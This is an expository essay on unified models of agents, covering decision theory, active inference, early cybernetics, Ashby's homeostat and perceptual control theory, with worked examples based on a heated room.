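# Unified models of agents: joining prediction, goals and choice in cybernetics, control theory and active inference

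## What a unified model of an agent has to join

In decision theory, control engineering and theoretical neuroscience, an agent is anything that predicts what will happen, prefers some outcomes to others and chooses what to do. It may be a person, an animal, a computer program or, on a loose reading, a thermostat. Most formal models use separate pieces of mathematics, with a probability distribution for the predictions, a utility function for the goal, and a rule that combines them into a choice. A unified model puts all three into a single logical structure. People have meant quite different things by this, and some are much easier to achieve than others.

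### A room with a heater

A heated room is about the smallest case in which all the difficulties come up. The target is 20 degrees. At each time step the agent picks an amount of heat u, and the temperature x then becomes

x′ = x + u − d + w

where d is a constant heat loss through the walls (often zero, to keep things simple) and w is a random disturbance that averages zero, such as an open door or a burst of sun. A negative u stands for cooling. The agent cannot see x. It has a thermometer, which shows y = x + v, where v is a random error.

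The temperature is the state, meaning everything about the surroundings that matters for what happens next, and the reading is an observation. Suppose the room is at 18 degrees, the heater adds 1.5, the walls lose 0.5 and a draught takes another 0.2. The new state is 18.8. If the thermometer reads 0.6 too high, the observation is 19.4, and an agent that trusted it would think the room was twice as close to the target as it is. If the agent does not know d, then d is also part of the state. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, treats unknown dynamics as extra hidden coordinates that the agent learns about along with the rest of the state.

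Because the agent cannot observe the state directly, it holds a belief, a probability distribution over states. A filter is a rule for updating this belief. In the usual filter, the agent first uses its model of how the state changes to turn the old belief into a prediction of the current state. It then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation, multiplying the predicted probability of each state by the probability that this state would have produced the observation, and rescaling so that the total is one.

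This can be done by hand if the room has only two possible temperatures, 18 and 20, and the thermometer shows only "low" or "fine" and is right four times in five. The agent starts with a probability of 0.2 for 18. The heater stays off for a step, during which a room at 20 has one chance in four of dropping to 18, and a room at 18 stays there. The predicted probability of 18 is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Then the thermometer shows "low". Multiplying each temperature's predicted probability by the chance of a "low" reading at that temperature gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for 18 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for 20, so the probability of 18 rises to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. The calculation doesn't use the agent's goal, so an agent that wanted the room at 18 would get the same figure.

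### Probability, utility and a rule of choice

The standard picture adds a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome (engineers reverse the sign and call it a cost), and a rule for choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the rule as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. Let the utility of a temperature be minus its squared distance from 20, so 20 scores 0, 19 and 21 score −1, and 18 and 22 score −4. The heater can add 0, 1 or 2 degrees, and nothing else disturbs the room. With the belief just computed, adding nothing has an expected utility of −4 × 8/11, about −2.91. Adding 2 degrees brings the room to 20 if it is at 18 and to 22 if it is already at 20, so its expected utility is −4 × 3/11, about −1.09. Adding 1 degree leaves the room one degree off in either case and scores −1. The agent therefore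 adds 1 degree, although adding 2 would be best if it knew the room was at 18, and adding nothing would be best if it knew the room was at 20.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed in 1944 to derive utilities from preferences between lotteries, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in detail. If the occupant is indifferent between a certain 19 degrees and a gamble with three chances in four of 20 and one in four of 18, then the utility of 19 is three quarters of the way from the utility of 18 to that of 20, which is −1 on the scale above. They proved that a person acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility function if her preferences meet four conditions. She can compare any two lotteries, her preferences do not run in a circle, slight changes in probability do not abruptly reverse them, and mixing the same third lottery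 into both options in the same proportion does not change her preference between them. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

That theorem takes the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived them from preferences too. He distinguished states of the world, about which the agent has beliefs, from outcomes, about which the agent has desires, and defined an act as a function from states to outcomes. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads is more likely, and given enough such comparisons, her preferences fix a single probability function. However, she must have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, many of them unrealistic, such as an act that leads to a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains.

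Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory attaches beliefs and desires to the same propositions, and treats acts as propositions that the agent has the power to make true. Unlike Savage's theory, it needs no nonsensical acts, but it allows the same preferences to fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. Keeping the objects of belief and desire separate therefore has a practical use, because on Savage's assumptions an observer can work out from choices alone how much of the behaviour to attribute to belief and how much to desire. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention that a person's preferences might satisfy all of Savage's axioms and yet have little to do with her actual beliefs and desires.

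Agents usually make choices in sequence, so it matters whether they have a plan or a policy. A plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, while a policy is a rule that gives an action for each thing the agent may have learned by then. Before the thermometer reading, 18 degrees had a probability of 0.4. The best plan at that point is to add 1 degree whatever the reading, which scores −1. A policy of adding 1 degree on "low" and nothing on "fine" does better. The thermometer shows "fine" with probability 0.56, and that reading lowers the probability of 18 degrees to 1/7, so leaving the heater off then scores −4/7 on average. The policy's expected score is 0.44 × (−1) + 0.56 × (−4/7) = −0.76. The reading therefore improves the expected score by 0.24, but only if the agent can act on it.

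Information theory supplies two more measures. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log p, and the entropy of a distribution is its average surprise. With logarithms to base 2, the belief that gives 0.4 to one temperature and 0.6 to the other has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin. After the reading, the entropy is 0.70 bits on average, so the agent can expect to gain about 0.27 bits of information.

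KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average extra surprise of someone who expects the distribution s when the truth is r, or Σ r log(r/s). We can write the goal as a distribution too, called a goal prior, with 0.9 on 20 degrees and 0.1 on 18. The divergence of the prediction from this goal is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9), about 0.45 bits. The divergence of the goal from the prediction is about 0.33 bits. Because the two directions can differ, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, but it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

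### What "unified" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model of an agent is unified if it includes prediction, goals and choice. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives a definition of an agent that is unified in this sense, starting from a machine with inputs, outputs and an internal state. The machine, together with an interpretation of it, counts as an agent if the interpretation assigns a belief to each internal state so that the beliefs follow Bayes' rule as inputs arrive, and if the output is always the best action for the current belief, given some reward function.

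In the worked example, the machine's internal state is a single number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability of one of two hidden states. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. Belief and choice are both visible in the machine. The goal is a table of four rewards, but the machine never observes a reward. The table is part of the interpretation, and the machine reflects it only in the position of the threshold.

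A stronger kind of unity needs a theorem. One engineer designs the filter without knowing the target, another designs the controller as though the thermometer were perfect, and the theorem guarantees that no joint design would have done better. Optimal control has results of this kind, but they depend on conditions. In the two-temperature room, a controller that received only the most probable temperature, 18, would add 2 degrees and score −1.09 when −1 was available. (Planning over whole beliefs avoids the mistake, usually at a much higher computing cost.)

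The most ambitious proposal uses one quantity for prediction, goals and choice. Levine compares the utility maximiser with what he calls an active predictor, a model from theoretical neuroscience in which the goal is a distribution over observations, or goal prior. The active predictor both updates its beliefs and chooses a policy by minimising a quantity based on surprise. For example, an animal whose goal prior puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C finds being colder surprising and acts to warm itself. A utility function can be translated into a goal prior by treating utility as the logarithm of the prior, up to an additive constant. With natural logarithms, utilities of 0 for 20 degrees and −4 for 18 correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.018.

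I̶t̶ The translation runs in both directions, so it cannot by itself establish that goals are a sort of prediction.

Turning utilities into a goal prior can also change the agent's behavior. Doubling every utility changes nothing for an expected-utility agent, but it sharpens the goal prior from 0.982 to 0.9997. Levine's active predictor also values informative observations, and a sharper goal prior reduces their relative weight, so the agent does less to seek information. Strictly, his version also uses two quantities, one to score beliefs and one to score policies, and its goal prior is separate from the agent's forecast.

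A goal prior also needs a source. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) gives the example of a paraglider who can try to climb a 1 km mountain, with a 0.6 chance of reaching the top, or a 1.5 km mountain, with a 0.4 chance. Failure means ending up in a chasm, which is worth 0. If the heights determine the goal prior, the two climbs tie, because each has an expected height of 0.6 km and the two distributions over outcomes have the same entropy. A cautious climber, whose utility rises less than in proportion to height, chooses the safer mountain. Building the goal prior from her utilities would break the tie in the same way, but the preference would then come from the utility function.

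### Four tests

Models of agents differ in where they store the goal. It may be in a utility function, a goal prior or the setting on a dial, or it may not be in the machine at all, as with Biehl and Virgo's table of rewards. Where the goal is stored affects what else changes when the goal changes. For example, turning the dial from 20 to 22 should not change the agent's estimate of the current room temperature.

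Another test is whether the model's agent will give up a present gain for information. In the room, an agent should give up any amount below 0.24 to look at the thermometer. Kuhn discusses a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 in one arm, a loss of 1 in the other, no way back out of either, and a cue nearby that shows which arm has the reward. Proponents of active inference had reported that an expected-utility agent is indifferent to the cue. Kuhn replies that the agent prefers the cue, because guessing is worth 0, while visiting the cue and then taking the correct arm is worth 1. The two sides may have different agents in mind. A fixed plan such as "cue, then left" is worth 0, the same as guessing, and an agent gets the 1 only if it follows a policy that chooses the arm after seeing the cue.

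An agent's reason for seeking information also matters. Levine points out that a utility maximiser values information only for what it can do with it, whereas the active predictor values information directly, looking one step ahead, as a substitute for planning that needs less computation. The drawback is that the active predictor also values readings that could not change any decision.

Models of agents differ in whether they can represent the agent's own future choices. Suppose Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens unbound and then sail home. A naive Ulysses counts that among his options and sets off, while a sophisticated one predicts that he will stay on the island once he hears the song, and has the crew tie him to the mast. Many models cannot represent such a prediction. In Levine's formula for the probability of a whole course of events, the policy is an input, so the agent works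 out what would happen if it followed the policy but not how likely it is to follow it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls the conventional approach "decoupled agency" and replaces it with agents that predict their own actions along with their perceptions, so that an action can count as evidence about the world.

The last test is whether the model has to contain something false in order to act. This would be so if the heater came on because the agent predicted 20 degrees while all its evidence pointed to 18, so that correcting the prediction would switch the heater off. Ordinary error is different. As Biehl and Virgo stress, an agent's beliefs can be consistent without being correct, and an agent with the wrong figure for the heat loss would do better with the right one.

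*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* offers a small instance.

In that paper, from 2025, a hungry agent gives a higher probability to outcomes in which it gets food, and its utility is the logarithm of that probability. The same logarithm is a standard score for forecasts, and accurate forecasts maximise it on average. If food turns up on three days in ten and hunger makes the agent forecast six, its average score falls from −0.61 to −0.79 in natural logarithms. The forecast is then less accurate, unless the agent acts to find food on six days in ten. Whether such a forecast could be a desire depends on what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, while a desire calls for changing the world to match it.

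## Purpose as negative feedback: the early cyberneticists

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, grew out of the problem of aiming anti-aircraft guns. In September 1940, as German aircraft bombed Britain, the mathematician Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and offered to help. As Najafi and Galison (2003) recount in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Wiener spent the next few years on what he called the anti-aircraft predictor.

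A gunner has to aim ahead of the target. If an aircraft flies at 100 metres a second and a shell takes 20 seconds to reach it, the aircraft will have moved 2 kilometres by then. The predictor was meant to extrapolate the aircraft's path from tracking data. But a pilot under fire swerves, and Galison (1994) describes the device as an attempt to replicate the intentions of an enemy the gunners could not see. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the current state and an intended one, in this case between the target and the exploding shells.

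Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow also knew that a machine steered by its own errors can overcorrect and swing further off with every correction. Wiener asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients did the same. Rosenblueth said that patients with purpose tremor did. The condition often goes with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. A patient with the tremor looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth. The three suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, treats this as a case where the analogy between animals and machines produced a specific hypothesis that physiologists could investigate.

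### The classification of 1943

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies an object's behaviour using only its inputs, which are outside events that modify the object, and its outputs, which are the changes the object makes in its surroundings. A cat and a torpedo can therefore belong to the same class, although they have almost nothing in common internally.

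Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow first separate active behaviour, where the object itself supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as that of a thrown stone or a soaring bird. Active behaviour is either random or purposeful. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. A clock has a use, but its behaviour is not purposeful because it does not run toward a final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in its own right.

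"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that the phrase "may be interpreted" in its definition of purposeful behavior is vague, but defends the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink chooses to drink and doesn't command each muscle separately. This is a strange argument in a paper that restricts itself to inputs and outputs, because it relies on what deciding is like for the person who decides. The paper discusses choice only here, and the person has already chosen when the feedback begins.

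Purposeful behaviour divides again according to whether it uses feedback. In negative feedback, the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next, and the correction opposes the error. A frog striking at a fly moves too fast to correct its course, so Rosenblueth and colleagues class the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. Yet they also claim that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas reconciles the two claims by taking the strike to need a signal only to start it, whereas behaviour with feedback is corrected throughout. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour with feedback. Teleology had a bad reputation because it suggested that a future event could cause a present one. Feedback does not require this, because the present error drives the present movement, which then changes the error.

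The last division is between predictive and non-predictive feedback. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, but a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be. The cat's prediction is first-order because it forecasts only one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow is of a higher order still. The senses limit what an animal can predict. A bloodhound on a trail cannot extrapolate because the scent gives it information about distance but not time. The nervous system also sets limits, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that rats and dogs probably cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions.

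In this scheme prediction is an optional addition to feedback, so an object can have a goal without forecasting anything. Second-order prediction comes closest to the forecasts a decision-maker needs, because the thrower foresees an effect of his own action. But the scheme does not include comparing the effects of several possible actions.

### A proportional controller in the heated room

Feedback devices are much older than the theory. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, traces them to a water clock that Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC, and goes on to James Watt's governor of 1788, which held a steam engine at a steady speed. In the heated room, the simplest such device is a proportional controller, which sets the heat in proportion to the error:

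u = k(r − x)

Here r is the reference value (the temperature set on the dial) and k is the gain (how strongly the heater responds). The example assumes an exact thermometer and no random disturbances. The dial is set to 20, the gain is 0.5 and the room loses 1 degree per step.

If the room starts at 20, the error is zero, so the heater stays off and the temperature falls to 19. The heater then adds 0.5 while the room loses 1 through the walls, which leaves 18.5. The next step gives 18.25, and each later step halves the remaining distance to 18. At 18 the error is 2 and the heater supplies exactly the 1 degree that the room loses, so the temperature stays two degrees below the dial setting. In general it settles d/k below the setting, because the heater gives no heat without an error.

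A gain of 1 halves the shortfall, but any gain k above 2 makes the swings grow, because each step multiplies the distance from the resting temperature by 1 − k. With a gain of 2.5, the room goes from 20 to 19, then 20.5, 18.25 and 21.6. Wiener compared this overshoot to purpose tremor.

Engineers usually remove the shortfall by having the controller add a running total of past errors, say a tenth of each, to its output. The room can then come to rest only when the error is zero, and at that point the running total has to be 1, the same as the heat loss. An observer might well call this number an estimate of the heat loss, although nobody gave the controller a model of the walls. (Later theorems ask when a good controller must contain something of this kind.)

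In the plain proportional controller, the goal is the number r, and changing it does not itself change the thermometer reading. The controller makes no predictions. Its heat output depends only on the current reading, so a room at 19 gets 0.5 degrees whether it is warming up or cooling down. It also makes no choices, because the formula gives one output for each reading without comparing alternatives. The controller therefore could not give up some warmth now for a better reading. However, the formula contains nothing false, since the 20 in it is a goal and not a claim about how warm the room is.

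### Taylor's objection

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor went through the 1943 definitions one by one. He noted, for instance, that if behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever the things around it move.

He had two more serious complaints. One was that an observer can read a purpose into almost anything. A clock that runs down at ten past four has used its own stored energy and reached a definite final position, so an observer could call ten past four its goal. The other was that people pursue things that do not exist. A man searching the house for matches when there are none cannot reach a correlation with them in time or space, and no signal from them can correct his search.

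Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, which appeared in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* (1950) as his rejoinder. They complained that he seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. They held that scientists have to recognise purpose from the act, whatever the actor is made of. Their example was a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car in place of a human driver.

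The car example is a fair answer to the first complaint. If the man dodges, the car turns after him, whereas nobody expects the clock to correct itself after being pushed forward an hour. Varying the conditions therefore rules out many of the purposes that an observer could invent after a single run. But the test is still too permissive, because a compass needle also swings back when someone pushes it, and a marble in a bowl rolls back. Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted the compass as purposeful, and Nahas notes that they revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour. As a result, purpose comes close to meaning any tendency to return to a resting point.

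Taylor's second complaint is a stronger objection to the 1943 definition. The proportional controller's goal is 20, but the room settles at 18, so an observer who looked for the final condition would name the wrong goal. The observer could discover the 20 by insulating the walls and watching the resting temperature rise, or by opening the controller. Suppose instead that the dial is set to 30 and the heater can add at most 1 degree per step, which is exactly what the room loses through the walls at 20. A room that starts at 20 will then stay there with the heater at full power. The device is working toward a condition that will never exist, which is possible because the goal is a setting in the controller and does not have to be an object in the world that sends signals.

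So the objection refutes a definition of purpose by final conditions, but not the concept of feedback. Wimsatt (1970) reads the dispute in much the same way in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, finding that Taylor and later critics mainly attacked the black-box assumptions and the word "teleological", while both sides accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition. An internal setting is still not enough to explain the man with the matches, because the dial can only stand for a quantity that the thermometer measures, and the man needs some idea of matches and of where they might be. Taylor's own account of purpose appealed to the agent's desires and beliefs, as decision theory does.

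### Ashby's homeostat

Someone has to choose the gain of a proportional controller, and if the sign is wrong, the controller will cool a cold room. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wanted to explain how an organism could find workable settings without a designer. He started from variables he called essential, such as body temperature and blood sugar, which must stay within limits for the animal to live. The goal is therefore a range of acceptable values. Ashby told a conference of cyberneticists in 1952 that the organism's task is to keep itself alive in a hostile and difficult world.

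Ashby built a machine called the homeostat in 1947 to demonstrate the idea. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes it as four interconnected units that sought a pattern of electrical currents able to resist outside disturbances. Incoming currents moved a pivoted magnet in each unit, and the magnet's position determined the current that the unit sent to the others. The magnet's distance from the centre represented an essential variable.

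Ashby's homeostat had two feedback loops. In the fast one, the units acted on each other continuously, and if their connections were suitable, the magnets returned to the centre after a push. Otherwise a magnet drifted to its limit, which triggered the slow loop. A switch in that magnet's unit then stepped to a new position, changing the strength and direction of the incoming currents to values that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept stepping until the magnets stayed within their limits. The four switches had 25 positions each, which gave 390,625 combinations to search.

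The heated room can do the same on a small scale. Suppose it has no heat loss, limits at 18 and 22 degrees, and a gain of −0.5. If it starts at 21, the heater adds half a degree, then three quarters, and the room reaches 22.25. Crossing the limit triggers a random draw of a new gain between −2 and 2. About half of these gains bring the room back toward 20, so it takes two draws on average. Ten rooms need 1,024 rounds on average if they are connected so that one bad gain forces them all to draw again, but only about five if each room can keep a good gain. Ashby similarly argued that trial and error is a practical way for brains to adapt only if their parts can adapt more or less separately.

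Unlike the proportional controller, the homeostat selects among alternatives. But it rejects a setting only after trying it and running into a limit. It cannot rule out a setting in advance by predicting its effects, and for an animal some of these trials would be fatal.

### Jonas's objection

Little happens to a homeostat if its magnet stays at its limit. Ashby compared an organism's essential variables to the dials of a ship, whose readings must stay within a certain range, but Nahas objects that keeping them there has nothing to do with the ship's continued existence. The philosopher Hans Jonas had made a similar, more general objection in the early 1950s, arguing that a feedback machine has no stake in its goal.

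*Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs, 2022), a draft paper, sets out Jonas's argument in detail. The argument begins with a human pilot steering a torpedo. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is her instrument. If a regulator that links the sensors to the rudder replaces her, it is just another mechanical part and has no purpose of its own. Jonas thinks it would also make no sense to say that the purpose had suddenly moved to the torpedo as a whole, so it must still belong to whoever wanted the ship sunk. An animal is different because it depends on its surroundings for the means to go on existing, and it acts out of that need. On this view, circular causation may be necessary for purpose but is not sufficient.

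The argument's weak step is from the parts to the whole. No single molecule in a cell has a purpose either, yet Jonas does not conclude that the cell has none. He needs some difference between a cell and a torpedo, and he thinks only a living observer can recognise it, from the inside. Sachs prefers the organisational approach from recent theoretical biology, which holds that an organism's structures channel flows of matter and energy so that the structures maintain one another and the whole system. A cell membrane, for example, holds together the chemistry that repairs the membrane. This is still circular causation, but it produces the system itself, unlike the feedback loop in a torpedo.

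Jonas seems right about the machines he was discussing, but his objection bears less on whether one model can combine prediction, goals and choice. If the heater's controller ran on a battery that failed permanently below 15 degrees, it would have something to lose, though only in a limited sense, since it still couldn't rebuild its own parts. The formula for the heat would stay the same. Having something to lose may explain where a goal comes from and whose it is, but it doesn't supply the missing forecast or the missing choice. Needs also don't determine all of an agent's goals, since people on hunger strike act against their need for food.

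### Adding choice and forecasts

Russell Ackoff, an American systems theorist, and Fred Emery, an Australian psychologist, tried to add choice to the feedback account of purpose in *On Purposeful Systems* (1972). They classed a thermostat as a system that maintains a state, because it can react to a given reading in only one way. A purposeful system can pursue the same goal by different means and can change its goal while conditions stay the same.

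They described a situation of choice with three sets of numbers. The probability of choice is how likely the agent is to take each action. The efficiency of an action for an outcome is the probability that the action, if taken, will produce that outcome. The relative value of an outcome is how much the agent prefers it to the others. Multiplying the three and summing the products over all actions and outcomes gives the expected value of the situation to the agent.

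Suppose the occupant of the room can switch on the heater, which warms the room by evening with probability 0.9, or light a stove, which does so with probability 0.6. He uses the heater on three evenings in four and the stove on the fourth, and values a warm room at 1 and a cold one at 0. The expected value is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.825. It would be 0.9 if he always used the heater.

Choice and value are now explicit, which is an advance on the 1943 paper. But the scheme describes the occupant's choices without producing them, and it does not explain why he ever lights the stove. He may believe that the stove works better, but efficiency is the actual probability of success, which stays at 0.6 whatever he believes. The forecast in the formula is therefore the observer's, and the agent's own forecast must be added separately.

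In *Anticipatory Systems* (1985), the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen defines an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself or its environment and changes its present state according to what the model predicts for a later time. The model has to run faster than the process it represents. Rosen divides the possible states into desirable and undesirable ones, and when the model predicts an undesirable state, the system acts to change that outcome. As with feedback, the future does not cause the system's present action, because the system responds to a forecast that exists in the present.

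A model with the correct heat loss predicts that the room will fall to 19 degrees if the heater stays off. The controller adds 1 degree in advance and the temperature stays at 20, whereas the proportional controller let it sink to 18. If the model puts the loss at 0.5 degrees, the room settles at 19.5, so the error in the model becomes an error in the temperature. This controller has both prediction and a goal, but as separate parts. The model makes the predictions, and the goal is a division of states into good and bad. Choice is the least developed of the three, since something outside the model has to determine which action to take for each forecast.

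The forecast of 19 degrees is also conditional on the heater staying off. As a prediction of the actual temperature, it is false, because the heater comes on and prevents the drop to 19. To predict the actual temperature, a model must include the heater's response, which depends on the prediction. In a simple case, we can solve for a prediction that accounts for its own effect. If the room is at 20 degrees, would lose 1 degree without heating, and has a heater that adds half of the predicted shortfall from 20, the only correct prediction is 19⅓ degrees, for which the heater adds a third of a degree.

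## Perceptual control theory: goals as settings for perception

Rosen's anticipatory controller needs a model of its surroundings, and a wrong number in the model leads to the wrong room temperature. William Powers, an American physicist who turned to psychology, thought most behaviour needs no such model. His perceptual control theory holds that organisms control what they perceive rather than what they do. A driver in a gusty crosswind turns the steering wheel constantly and irregularly, while her view of the lane ahead hardly changes. According to the theory, she controls the view, and her hands make whatever movements keep it steady.

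Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960), in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, gave an early account of the theory, which Powers extended in a 1973 book. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, complained that a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* had misled psychologists and biologists. The arrow labelled "input", which enters the diagram from the left, is the reference value, but readers took it for a stimulus. A machine's reference value comes from outside only because people set the machine's dials. An organism's reference values arise inside it, and Powers also called them purposes. Jonas had likewise denied that the torpedo's purpose was its own, but his reason was that a torpedo has no needs, whereas Powers asked only where the setting comes from.

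### Why the output mirrors the disturbance

Powers's standard experiment uses a cursor on a screen. A person tries to hold the cursor on a mark by moving a handle, while a computer adds a slowly varying random disturbance to the cursor's position. Let p be the perceived position of the cursor, o the position of the handle (the output) and w the disturbance. Then

p = o + w

e = r − p

o = Ge

The first equation describes the surroundings. The second subtracts the perception from the reference value r, which is 0 if the person aims for the mark, and gives the error e. In the third, G is the gain, as in the proportional controller. Solving the three together gives

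p = (Gr + w)/(1 + G)

o = G(r − w)/(1 + G)

Powers estimated a gain of at least 30 for most practised subjects. With G = 30 and r = 0, a disturbance that would push the cursor up by 10 centimetres moves it up by only 0.32 centimetres, because the handle moves down by 9.68 centimetres. The handle's movements are therefore equal and opposite to the disturbance, to within about 3 per cent. The person sees only the cursor and cannot tell how much of its position comes from the computer and how much from her own hand. She doesn't need to know, because any part of the disturbance that still shows in the cursor makes her hand move to oppose it.

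A gain of 30 would have made the heated room's temperature swing wildly. The handle would also swing wildly if it jumped to each newly computed position, so Powers's simulations move the output only a fraction of the way at each step. With this gain, moving 1/31 of the way reaches the resting point in one step, and moving more than 2/31 of the way makes the swings grow.

None of these equations contains a forecast. As in the proportional controller, the reference value is a goal rather than a prediction, although active inference later treated such settings as predictions.

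The equations also pose a problem for experimental psychology. An experimenter who varies the disturbance and records the handle's movements will find a precise law relating the two, but the law describes how the handle affects the cursor, and we learn little about the person from it. When Powers changed that relationship so that the handle had less effect near the centre of the screen, the handle movements followed the inverse of the new curve, although most subjects noticed no difference.

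Powers applied the same reasoning to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose a rat keeps its intake at 2 pellets a minute. If each pellet requires 10 presses, the rat will press 20 times a minute, and if that number doubles, it will press 40 times. If each pellet requires 10 presses but the rat also gets one free pellet a minute, it should press only 10 times. Animals do press faster when each pellet requires more presses, at least until the effort becomes extreme, and they press less when some of their food is free. A single reference value accounts for both findings, though a psychologist might describe them as two separate effects of reward on behaviour.

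### Goals that set other goals

The 1960 theory arranges many such loops in a hierarchy. Only the lowest loops act on muscles, and a higher loop's output is the reference value of a lower one. Powers and colleagues rejected adding the higher loop's output to the lower loop's, because controllers that act on the same variable tend to counteract each other.

Take someone reaching for a glass. The top loop perceives a distance of 20 centimetres between hand and glass, and its reference value is zero. Its output is a new reference value for the loop below, which senses the angle of the elbow, say 120 degrees where the present angle is 90. The output of the elbow loop in turn sets reference values for the lengths of the muscles, longer for the biceps and shorter for the triceps. At the bottom, loops that sense muscle length activate the muscles until the lengths match these settings. If the person's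 sleeve catches on the table, the muscle lengths will be wrong and the bottom loops will pull harder, perhaps before the hand has strayed far enough for the top loop to respond. (A real reach also involves the shoulder and the wrist.)

Parker, Willett and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory*, credit this arrangement with explaining why the reflexes that hold a limb in place don't resist voluntary movement. In the hierarchy, the reflexes' reference values change and the reflexes themselves move the limb to its new position, so the brain doesn't have to switch them off first.

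The hierarchy is also why Powers thought most movements need no prediction. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, explains the argument using the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein's 1935 observation that movements depend on more than the nervous system. How a door opens, for example, also depends on its weight, the oil in its hinges and the wind outside. To compute the right muscle signals in advance, a brain would need to know all of these, as well as the masses of the arm's segments and the changing leverage at each joint. A feedback loop needs only the current value of the variable it controls. Yin adds that a thermostat that forecast the weather from the colour of the leaves could not control the temperature, however powerful its computer. That may be true if it relied on forecasts alone, but a controller can forecast a disturbance and then correct the remaining error.

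### Conflict and reorganization

Perceptual control theory treats indecision as a conflict between loops. Suppose a room would stay at 20 degrees by itself, and two loops with a gain of 30 control it, one with a reference value of 18 and the other with 22. The room stays at 20 because one loop cools it by 60 degrees while the other heats it by 60, so neither reaches its goal. Similarly, a person who wants both to stay at a party and to leave has two higher loops that send incompatible settings to the loops that control walking.

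A still higher loop can end a conflict by changing one of the settings. If a large error still persists, a process that Powers called reorganization randomly changes the loops and their connections until the error falls. Reorganization resembles the slow loop in Ashby's homeostat, and Powers and colleagues list Ashby's *Design for a Brain* among the works that gave them key ideas. The bacterium *E. coli* does something similar when it keeps swimming while conditions improve and turns in a random direction when they get worse.

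Neither mechanism compares options by their likely results. In one of Powers's experiments, subjects saw four cursors, each with its own disturbance, and used a single handle that moved the odd-numbered cursors one way and the even-numbered ones the other. They could control at least 16 different things, such as the position of one cursor, whether two were level or whether three lined up, but only one at a time. Powers argued that the subject must determine which one is controlled, because neither the apparatus nor the handle movements could. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why a subject picks one over the others.

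### The test for the controlled variable

An observer who sees the handle moving cannot tell which of the 16 the subject has picked. Powers's method for finding out is the most useful part of the theory for experimenters. The experimenter guesses which variable the subject controls, disturbs it, and calculates how much it would vary if nobody were controlling it. If it varies much less than that, the guess may be right. The experimenter then blocks the subject's view of the variable. If the variable starts to drift, the subject needed to perceive it to control it.

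Powers summarised the comparison in a stability factor, which is one minus the ratio of the expected to the observed standard deviation. A cursor that is expected to wander by 50 millimetres but wanders by only 5 has a factor of −9, and one that wanders as much as expected has a factor of 0. In the experiment with four cursors, the one the subject had chosen typically scored between −4 and −9, while the others scored close to 0 on ten-minute runs. The subject lost control of the chosen cursor when it was covered with a strip of cardboard, but covering the others made no difference.

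The test is stricter than the 1943 account of purpose, which had trouble excluding compass needles and marbles. An experimenter who accounts for the slope of the bowl will expect the marble to roll back, so its return is not evidence of control. The marble also has no perception that the experimenter could block. The test also identifies the reference value, the value the variable settles at when nothing disturbs it. But experimenters can test only the variables that someone has thought of.

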